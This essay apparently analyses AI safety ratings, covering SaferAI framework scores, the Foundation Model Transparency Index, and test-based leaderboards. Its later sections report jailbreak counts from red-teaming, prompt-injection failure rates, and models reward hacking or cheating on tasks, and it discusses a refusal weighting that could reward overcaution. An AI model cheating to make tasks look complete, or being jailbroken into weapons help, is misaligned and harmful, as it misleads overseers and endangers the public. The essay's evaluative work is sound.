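One governance criterion is whether a company involves external auditors. The marks below show how much the rating depends on how strongly the policy is worded.

| Company | What the company promises | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Annual external audits of compliance with its framework | 90% |
| Anthropic | Outside reviews about once a year, limited to whether it followed its procedures | 75% |
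| Cohere | Outside testing of its security and models | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Outside experts where needed | 10% |

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, writes that it "will engage in annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". Google DeepMind writes that it will analyse the risk when a model nears a danger threshold, "involving internal and external experts as needed". The assessors called Google DeepMind's statement tentative and noted that it didn't mention an independent review.

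The criterion makes up half of the marks for auditing. Auditing is a fifth of governance, and governance is a quarter of the total:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025

(90 − 10) × 0.025 = 2 points

If Google DeepMind replaced its sentence with G42's, its overall score would rise from 20% to 22% and overtake Meta's, though the two companies would finish about level on the slightly different totals in the study's appendix. Google DeepMind would get the points as soon as it published the sentence, even though the practical improvement would come from hiring auditors and giving them proper access.

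Google DeepMind weakened a commitment in its framework. In version 2.0, the company's safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough to release, "will be updated" through further testing and threat research. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI lowered the company's mark for monitoring safeguards as a result.

Small differences between companies' scores don't mean much, because the marks are not exact. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable assessors could disagree about them. The study gives G42's mark for internal audit as 10%, 25% and 50% in different places. Going from 10% to 50% would change G42's total by one point, which is the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

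### Copying the best clauses

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best mark any company had earned on each criterion and combining those marks using the normal weights. The result was 51%, against a median of 18%. They present this as evidence that stronger commitments are feasible. But since companies have already published the clauses that earned those marks, a typical company could nearly triple its score by copying them, even if it didn't intend to follow them.

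Companies have more room for copying in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, than in risk analysis, where the ceiling is 28% and the median is 17%. They can borrow governance clauses from banks and nuclear operators, which have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. They have less to borrow for risk analysis, because no company has worked out how to state an acceptable level of AI risk in terms that outsiders could check.

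Google DeepMind again shows what this could mean. If it copied only the best governance clauses, its mark for governance would rise from 11% to 75%:

(75 − 11) / 4 = 16 points

These promises would raise Google DeepMind's total from 20% to 36% and put it in first place, ahead of Anthropic, with no change to its tests or safeguards. Keeping the promises would take considerable work, because the company would have to set up a risk committee, appoint an executive risk officer and let internal auditors review its decisions. Its score would be the same whether or not it did these things.

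The ceiling is probably a little too high, because taking the best of twelve marks on each of 65 criteria tends to select marks where the assessors were generous. It may also overstate what the leading developers could realistically promise, since on 24 of the criteria the best mark belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, or that smaller companies write ambitious documents because they face less pressure to act on them. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for giving its board or the board's risk committee the final decision on risks. A company can make that promise much more easily if its models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold.

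### G42 and the help it had from SaferAI

SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 then ranked third overall among the twelve companies and second in governance. The study discloses the connection several times but doesn't explain how much of the text SaferAI contributed.

SaferAI's advice may have made the framework better, since SaferAI knows a lot about risk management. G42 may also have scored well because its advisers knew what the assessors would look for. Both explanations could be true, and the score can't distinguish between them.

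The marks for external audits may be inconsistent. The assessors criticised Anthropic because its outside reviews cover only procedural compliance. G42's external audits also check compliance, and G42 promises other outside advice only "as deemed appropriate", yet it scored 90% and Anthropic 75%. This may be because G42 commits to annual audits and Anthropic only to "approximately annual" ones. The difference is worth less than half a point of the total score.

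G42 also has little effect on the wider findings, since removing it would lower the peer ceiling by only about 1.5 points. But SaferAI can't be fully independent when it rates a document it helped write. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest that arises when organizations pay their own raters.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or choose an auditor with little expertise, and still get a good mark. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether a company follows its framework, and that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

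The opposite error is also possible, because a company with good practices but a thin document gets a low score. SaferAI partly defends this by saying that it chose practices it thinks companies should document publicly, so that outsiders can hold companies to them.

Their main example of a broken promise is xAI, which had committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues, who cite AI Lab Watch. The final version, published in August 2025, had no such thresholds. It is not known whether xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

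The ratings reflected part of this. xAI lost marks where it had weakened its wording, and its total of 16% is below the median. But it still got 75% for reporting its risks publicly, because its framework clearly lists the risks it covers, and only 25% on a separate criterion for sharing evaluation results. The missing system card couldn't lower any mark, because the assessors score only the framework. Still, critics could accuse xAI of breaking a promise only because it had made one in writing, so even a promise made for show can be useful to outsiders.

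*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, co-written by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, comes closest to a broader test that compares promises with conduct at many companies. The 16 companies it scored averaged about 53%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, cites what appears to be the same study. It reports that companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which help people recognise AI-generated content, and worst on protecting model weights.

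SaferAI's marks give a different impression of security. Companies describe their protection against theft more precisely than their protection against misuse, with best marks of 74% and 40% respectively. Amazon got the 74% for almost three pages on security that name specific encryption standards. These marks alone do not show that companies write well about security and then neglect it.

But the White House study also scored what companies had made public. Anyone can see whether a company has announced a watermark, but companies have good reasons to keep security details secret, so the low security scores may reflect secrecy more than neglect.

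The two studies do agree on which companies do better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) came top in the White House study, and they average 24% in SaferAI's ratings, against 14% for the other six companies. Better documentation could again explain some of this lead. Stelling and colleagues leave it to future research to compare the strength of commitments with documented practice.

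### Why companies weakened their frameworks

Two of the twelve companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, updated their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks for changes they made. If companies were writing their frameworks to please SaferAI, we would expect changes that gain marks, such as replacing "may" with "will".

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams test its safeguards | It may give outside teams unredacted documents |
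| xAI | It notifies law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee risk | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar changes earlier. OpenAI dropped a programme for finding unknown kinds of catastrophic risk, along with its safety drills. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats that the security standard required for the model had to withstand.

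The most important changes concern pausing. The Future of Life Institute found that four developers had retreated from their pause pledges. One of them, Anthropic, did so in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

SaferAI had scored version 2.2, so its ratings don't show what the change cost. But the weights allow an estimate. Anthropic had 50% on the criterion for halting development when safeguards are inadequate, and that criterion makes up 3.25% of the total:

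50 × 0.0325 = 1.6 points

If Anthropic lost the whole mark and nothing else changed, its score would fall from 34% to just under 33%, and OpenAI would probably take first place. That is a modest penalty for giving up one of the policy's central promises. G42 earned 2.25 points, more than Anthropic would lose, from its clauses on external auditors.

Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a long explanation of its decision. Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued in a post on the new version that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. For example, if finding danger automatically stops development, the people running the tests have a reason not to find it.

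Competition was also a reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 2.2 already had a similar provision, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

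Other developers have made similar allowances. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can consider competitors' models when they decide what is safe enough. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

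This argument has some force, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, which would leave the world no safer. But if every company bases its standards on its competitors', any company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to do the same. Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who worry about this, and suggest that companies may need some way to coordinate.

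Some of the edits may have been sensible corrections. A company can also improve its internal practice while simplifying its public document. But xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify their changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the edits corrected the policies or weakened the companies' commitments.

### California's fines

California's SB 53 gives developers another reason to write cautiously. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. A promise that "we will pause" is much easier to violate than a statement that "we may pause", so the wording that earns points from SaferAI can increase a company's legal risk. If Google DeepMind copied G42's sentence about annual audits, it would gain two points but might be fined for any year it skipped the audit.

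The law can't fully explain the vaguer wording. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks before the governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, although the bill had been public since January and they may have anticipated it. A fine of $1 million is also small for companies that spend billions on computing. An official finding that a developer had broken its own safety policy might do more damage, especially if someone used it in a lawsuit. It is unclear what would count as a violation.

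By contrast, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires signatories to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria, so a framework that is too vague could fail.

A company that publishes more than one safety document could also, in principle, put ambitious promises in the one that raters read and cautious ones in the one that regulators enforce. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and SaferAI rated the policy because it was more comprehensive. There is no evidence that Anthropic intended to divide its promises this way, and a court might treat both documents as binding.

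Fining companies for breaking their promises could make the ratings more accurate, even if it lowers the scores. A company can easily make a firm promise that nobody can enforce, so the promise is weak evidence of what the company will do. A company that leaves the promise in its framework despite the risk of a fine is more likely to intend to honour it. But the state would have to detect violations, which is difficult without independent audits.

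### How strongly the ratings pull

Stelling and colleagues expect public ratings to encourage improvement, and write that research suggests companies often respond to them. The evidence they cite is thin, since none of the four works is about AI developers. Three concern corporate reputation, covering how socially responsible companies attract staff and how naming and shaming affects corporate offenders. The fourth is a 1997 study of contraceptive use among Nigerian students, which must have been cited by mistake.

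The weakened frameworks suggest that ratings influence companies only weakly, at least compared with competition and the wish to stay flexible. Several companies lost points they could have kept by leaving their frameworks unchanged. Ratings may still have had some effect, since companies might have cut their commitments further without them. Companies might also respond to ratings where this is easy, by adding clauses about committees and reporting, while dropping promises that could delay a product.

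Companies that don't care much about a score have little reason to game it, so their frameworks may still be a fair guide to what they are willing to promise. But a score that companies don't care much about probably won't make them much safer.

### Why raters disagree about Meta

A company that dislikes its score can often cite a better one from another rater. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch puts Meta 15 points below. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher, giving it a C and Meta a D+.

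Most of the disagreement comes from what each rater counts. SaferAI reads only each company's framework, and Meta's is more explicit in several places. It sets out scenarios in which Meta's models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an automated attack on a well-protected company, and describes how Meta would look for new risks after release. Meta scored 41% for its analysis of how harm could occur, and Google DeepMind scored 13%. Google DeepMind also lost marks for relying on phrases that leave it discretion.

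Broader ratings such as AI Lab Watch can also count safety research and system cards, which SaferAI leaves out. Google DeepMind does better on these broader ratings. AI Lab Watch's last update came before Meta's fuller framework and safety report.

Meta's lead in SaferAI's ratings also depends on the weights. Meta is ahead in three of the four groups, but Google DeepMind leads by seven points in risk treatment, which covers the actual safeguards. If risk treatment counted for more than about 34% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would score higher than Meta. SaferAI gives no special reason for weighting the four groups equally, and a reader who cares most about safeguards could reasonably rank Google DeepMind above Meta.

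Similar criteria can also produce different rankings. Even with SaferAI's indicators, the AI Safety Index's reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta on safety frameworks in both of the latest editions. They chose one letter grade for the whole domain by judgement, while SaferAI's assessors added up 65 marks.

Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings complement each other because they measure different things. That is a fair point, but most readers see only a company's name next to a number. Meta could truthfully say that it beat Google DeepMind in a published safety rating, and few people would realise that the rating covered only the wording of a document.

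## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much each company tells the public about its flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. It assesses the documents themselves, while SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute use documents as evidence of safety. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models run the index with colleagues at other American universities.

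A company that publishes the cost of training its model only to gain a point still gives the public the information the raters wanted. One can therefore ask separately whether a public rating gets companies to disclose more and whether companies that disclose more are safer.

### How a company earns a point

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, with no half marks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and how the company polices that use.

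Some points require much more disclosure than others. To score on model cost, IBM disclosed that it had spent about $10 million on its Granite model, including $4 million on data processing. Only one other company gave a figure. To score on compute provider, a company only has to say whose computers it used, and nine of the 13 companies did.

Two researchers independently score every indicator for every company. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. They then sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week for a first reply. Emails and video calls often followed. A company can contest a zero by pointing to a document, explaining an unclear statement or publishing new information. Companies clarified or changed their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points during this stage. AI21 Labs gained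 19 points. By comparison, only six points separated Google from OpenAI in the final scores.

A company can also game a transparency index by publishing statements that satisfy an indicator but tell readers very little. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) acknowledges that its scorers usually rounded half-points up, and that a company could earn points by openly stating that it did not share something. Early editions also gave credit for describing a model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". The team has since replaced that indicator with one for disclosing which capabilities the company specifically trained for. Companies could also publish false statements, since the scorers judge whether an answer contains the required information but have no step for checking whether it is true.

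### The rise in 2024

For the first edition, in October 2023, the team searched the internet for information that ten companies had already published. The average score was 37, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In May 2024, the team kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports. Fourteen developers submitted reports, and the average score rose to 58.

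Most of that rise came from information that developers disclosed through the exercise. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. New information accounted for about half of the points of AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha (a German developer) and Writer (an American one that sells to businesses).

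AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a score rising without a change of model. The team scored its Jurassic-2 model in both editions, and the score rose from 25 to 75. In the process, the company published the first model card for Jurassic-2 (a short document describing a model and its limits) and an estimate of the carbon emissions from building it. OpenAI was also scored on the same model, GPT-4, in both editions and gained one point.

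The other seven points of the rise are harder to explain. Changes in the sample of companies can't account for much, since the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. A likelier reason is that the first search missed information. In 2025 the team tested this kind of search by running an AI agent alongside its own researchers for six companies. The agent found information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. Scores that depend on outsiders finding a company's documents therefore tend to be too low.

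### Why the average fell in 2025

In December 2025 the average score fell to 40.69. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported this as an industry-wide decline, while acknowledging that the criteria had changed. The companies in the sample, the indicators, and the writers of some reports had all changed.

The table shows the nine companies that the team scored in both 2024 and 2025. Some of the earlier scores come from adding up the published changes.

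| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
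| Average of all nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | |
| Average of the six in every edition | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | |

Five developers from 2024 were missing in 2025, and they had averaged about 63. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The fall of 17.2 points breaks down as follows:

17.2 = 2.6 (companies that left) + 6.1 (change at the nine) + 8.5 (newcomers)

Nearly two thirds of the fall therefore came from scoring different companies, and only the remaining 6.1 points can reflect a change in how companies behaved.

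Even those 6.1 points partly reflect the new method. The team kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making several stricter. Anthropic and Mistral had also stopped writing their own reports. The seven companies that wrote reports in both years lost less than two points on average despite the harder indicators, but that average includes large gains by IBM and Writer. The other five lost 12 points on average, and it is unclear from the scores alone how much of this was due to stricter marking.

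The disclosures that companies withdrew are better evidence, because they don't depend on the marking. Wan and colleagues compared what companies disclosed about their flagship models in each year:

- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024, and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data, the computing power it used and the resulting emissions. It gave none of these for its newer model.
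- Meta had said that it used 16,000 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report.
- Mistral had submitted an open model, and now submitted a closed one.

The researchers selected these examples and did not count every case, but the examples show that some companies did become more secretive. The rankings also fit this: among the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two in 2025. Stricter marking alone would not obviously reverse the order, since all six were scored on the same indicators, though the new questions may have suited some companies better than others.

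Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

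### What effort buys

The seven companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54 points. The six whose reports the team had to write averaged 25.

Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that companies can reveal facts that no outsider could find, such as an organisation chart. The upstream results support this, since on 59% of upstream indicators the only companies to score had written their own reports. The figure was 17% for indicators about the model and 22% for downstream ones.

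The other explanation is that secretive companies don't volunteer to write transparency reports. To test this, the team looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as the model's weights. Writing a report gives a company no advantage on these. Companies that wrote reports still scored 4.6 out of six, against 3.5 for those that didn't.

The difference looks small partly because all 13 companies earned two of the six indicators, terms of use and a change log. On the other four, companies without their own reports scored 1.5 and the rest scored 2.6, so the first group earned 58% as much. Across the whole index, it earned 46% as much. Four indicators are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that much of the gap would exist even if every company had put in the same effort.

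Anthropic is an exception to the pattern. It did not write a report, but it discussed its draft scores with the team at length and received a final score of 46, higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote reports.

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. IBM earned part of it by filling in the form well, since almost all its answers follow the format of the team's example answers. But formatting can't explain most of the score. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did. It described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and gave outside parties such as auditors access to the data. IBM may also have had less to lose from disclosure, because the most secretive developers were those whose models probably took the most computing power to train.

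### The team's ties to companies

IBM is also a partner of the Stanford centre, as is Google. Wan and colleagues disclose both relationships and say that neither affected the results. Readers can partly check this, because the team publishes each company's report.

A more direct conflict arose when Kevin Klyman, the paper's second author, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had finalised all scores before then, Klyman did no work on the project afterwards, and Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, independently reviewed his contributions. This account doesn't cover when Klyman began discussing the job, which matters because the team scored Google's report that summer. Google's score shows no sign of favouritism, since it fell six points and ended up close to the average.

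### Why the large developers score in the middle

The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum in 2025: Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. They finished between fourth and ninth out of 13, with only DeepSeek, on 32, among them. (One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores of 46 and 31 used elsewhere fit the published average.)

Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking would push companies to improve only until they are no longer near the bottom.

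The scores could also bunch by chance. If ranks were random, five given companies would land within six neighbouring places about 3% of the time. But the team also grouped companies in several other ways, including by country, by type of customer and by whether they release their models openly. With that many comparisons, the chance of finding at least one pattern this striking is higher than 3%.

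Coordination through the Forum is possible, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence for it, and the answers don't look coordinated. Amazon and Google finished two points apart but got different results on 18 of the 100 indicators. Meta got the same result as each of the other four on fewer than 70% of indicators.

If companies were reacting to their rank, the five companies' scores should have moved closer together after the first edition. The range narrowed from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, but almost entirely because Amazon, which was last in 2023 with 12 points, rose to 41. Without Amazon, the ranges are 18, 13 and 15, which shows no clear trend. Amazon's rise fits the hypothesis, while Meta's score fell by 29 points in a single edition.

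The hypothesis also depends on which companies one counts. xAI builds frontier models too, but it did not write a report and tied for last place. Microsoft, the Forum's sixth member, declined to take part, and the team did not score it. Declining may be the easiest way for a company to avoid a low rank, but it doesn't always work. The team scored six other companies that had submitted nothing.

A simpler explanation is that large developers keep some subjects secret and are open about others, which would give them about the same middling total even if they had never thought about their rank. Anthropic earned at most three of the 34 upstream points, so it must have earned at least 43 of the other 66, a fairly high score on everything except how it builds its models. Large companies have lawyers and policy staff who write usage policies anyway, and these policies earn many of the downstream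 points. The companies also have strong reasons to say nothing about training. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over their data, and Google told the team that publishing figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets.

The claim that large developers gain little from a high rank has better support. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and some developers in the 2024 edition said they took part because customers had asked about transparency. Business customers can use details about training data or risk tests when choosing a supplier, while most chatbot users probably don't look for them. If so, companies disclose more when buyers reward them for it, and the ranking itself adds little pressure.

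### What the score says about safety

A high total says little about safety, partly because most of the indicators cover other subjects. The groups of indicators on risks, safeguards, monitoring after release and accountability make up only 25 of the 100. OpenAI and DeepSeek finished three points apart, but they disclosed very different things:

| Group of indicators | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
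| Computing power | 0% | 44% |
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 20% |
| Total score | 35 | 32 |

Someone worried about dangerous models would learn much more from OpenAI's disclosures, but the totals hide this.

Companies can earn points by disclosing that they lack a safeguard. OpenAI's only new disclosure in 2024 was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that OpenAI could not detect text from GPT-4. The disclosure benefited the public and earned OpenAI a point, but it did not make GPT-4 safer.

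A disclosure's value for safety depends on whether outsiders can check it. Companies score on one indicator by publishing the code and prompts they used to evaluate their model's risks. Independent researchers can then repeat the tests and find out whether the company chose easy ones or misreported the results, which makes the disclosure hard to fake for long. Only IBM scored on this indicator, although four companies published risk evaluations when they released their models.

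Another indicator is whether a company describes what it does to prevent theft of its model. Eight of the 13 companies scored on it, but readers can't tell from a description whether the security measures are strong or whether staff follow them.

Disclosures on the theft indicator can also change quickly. In the study of the White House commitments, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about security against theft by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues found more disclosure a year later and attribute the change partly to their own index, which led some companies to publish new information. The two samples differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But at least some companies probably had security measures all along and had not described them.

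Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, but no company scored on the indicator for disclosing train-test overlap, which is how much of the test data also appeared in a model's training data. A model trained on the test questions can do well by reproducing memorized answers, so its score may overstate how well it would handle new problems. Readers need the overlap figure to judge how far to trust the results.

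The same problem could affect safety tests. If a model has trained on the exact harmful requests in a test, it may refuse those and still answer similar requests that are worded differently. Outsiders can measure the overlap only if they can see the training data, and IBM was the only company that gave them access.

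## Scoreboards built on tests of models

Some newer scoreboards rank companies' models by how they respond to raters' requests rather than by what the companies publish, so a company can't move up by editing a policy. Three of these appeared in 2026: FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard in July, and Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index in December.

### The cost of defeating a safeguard

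FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, estimates the cost of a jailbreak from attempts to get models to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that testers ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 with expert guidance. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk area.

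The testers found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Expert-guided attacks produced 385 of the Grok jailbreaks and 231 of the Gemini ones. If each successful attack counts once, about 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. The published costs assume a low-effort attacker, so an expert could probably find a jailbreak for less.

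The figure of about $14,200 for the two models that withstood the attacks is only a lower limit, so the leaderboard can't show which of them is harder to break. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks and left the more complex ones out of its first version, so an attacker might still break a model that passed. The leaderboard may also overstate the danger of a cheap jailbreak, because the testers did not assess how useful the answers would be to a real attacker, and the instructions may not work.

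### How the costs compare with the grades

| Company | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over $14,200 | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | Over $14,200 | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | About $278 | C (2.01) | 20% |
| xAI | About $58 | F (0.65) | 16% |

The three raters put the companies in the same order, apart from FAR.AI's tie at the top. This is weak evidence that companies with better policies also have better safeguards. With four companies and a tie for first, there are only 12 possible orders, so a match with either scorecard would happen by chance one time in 12. The two scorecards also share some indicators, so they aren't independent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't fit the pattern, because it put Google ahead of OpenAI in 2025.

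The test results also show how large the gaps between developers are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C from the Future of Life Institute, only 0.27 points apart, but finding a jailbreak for OpenAI's model cost at least 51 times as much as finding one for Google DeepMind's. By cost, Google DeepMind looks close to xAI instead.

Tests could also reveal a company with strong safeguards and poor documents, or the reverse. FAR.AI found neither among these four companies, and it didn't test Meta, the company the document-based raters disagree about most.

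### Google at both ends of the table

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, two professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded the security company Gray Swan in 2023. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, though it doesn't have results for every model on every benchmark. The benchmarks cover misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and how models behave as agents that carry out tasks for a user.

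One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to make a task look complete, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded.

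The table lists the best and worst failure rates. Its first two rows come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on the tracker.

| Test | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
| Reward hacking | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Public contest, November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |

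Google came first on one test and last on another, with different models. Even on the same test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A ranking based on one model from each company, like FAR.AI's, therefore depends heavily on which models the rater picks. Scorecards based on company-wide policies avoid this problem, but they can't show that one of a company's products is much worse than another.

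Two tests of the same behaviour can also disagree. On CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark of cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was next, at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model in that test must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time. On Gray Swan's benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. The OpenAI models may have been different versions, and the tasks certainly differed. Even the wording of a task may affect the result, since Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

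Gray Swan's misuse tests also show a smaller gap between Google and OpenAI than FAR.AI found. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, a fourfold difference. The gap may be smaller because Google has improved its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro, or because the two groups used different methods. Gray Swan measured the success rate per attempt and FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak, which are not comparable.

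### Refusing harmful requests without refusing everything

A model that refused every request would score very well on most tests of misuse. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index tries to correct for this by giving models both harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives the first more weight.

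Artificial Analysis's index draws on five evaluations and covers 56 models. It includes only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and child abuse. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends on context.

The extra weight on refusals could reward too much caution. Suppose refusing harmful requests counted for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for one third. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. If its developer made it more cautious, and it refused 99% and answered only 75%, it would score 91. These weights are invented, but any weighting sets a rate at which a developer can trade usefulness for points.

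Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services. It runs open models on its own machines without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block harmful requests and answers. This fairly represents what an attacker can do, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. But the index is meant to help buyers choose, and the results are a less fair guide for a business that would keep the filters on. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also did worst on Gray Swan's tracker.

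### Tuning a model to the test

Tests let developers game a rating in a new way, by training a model on the test itself. Four of the five evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index are public. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the source of one of them, has more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, including 500 in a public dataset. A developer could train its model to refuse exactly those 500. Raters defend against this mainly by keeping test material secret. Scale AI keeps some prompts private, Gray Swan keeps all its benchmark items private, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. But a developer that can run a private test repeatedly can still learn from its scores, and Gray Swan (2026) says that leading developers use its benchmarks to test their models before release. FAR.AI also showed each company its full findings before publication, partly so that the company could improve its security. If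 a developer fixed only those weaknesses, its next score would overstate its overall security, although the fixes would be real. Attackers use the same well-known techniques as the tests, so training against them does more good than adding a paragraph to a policy.

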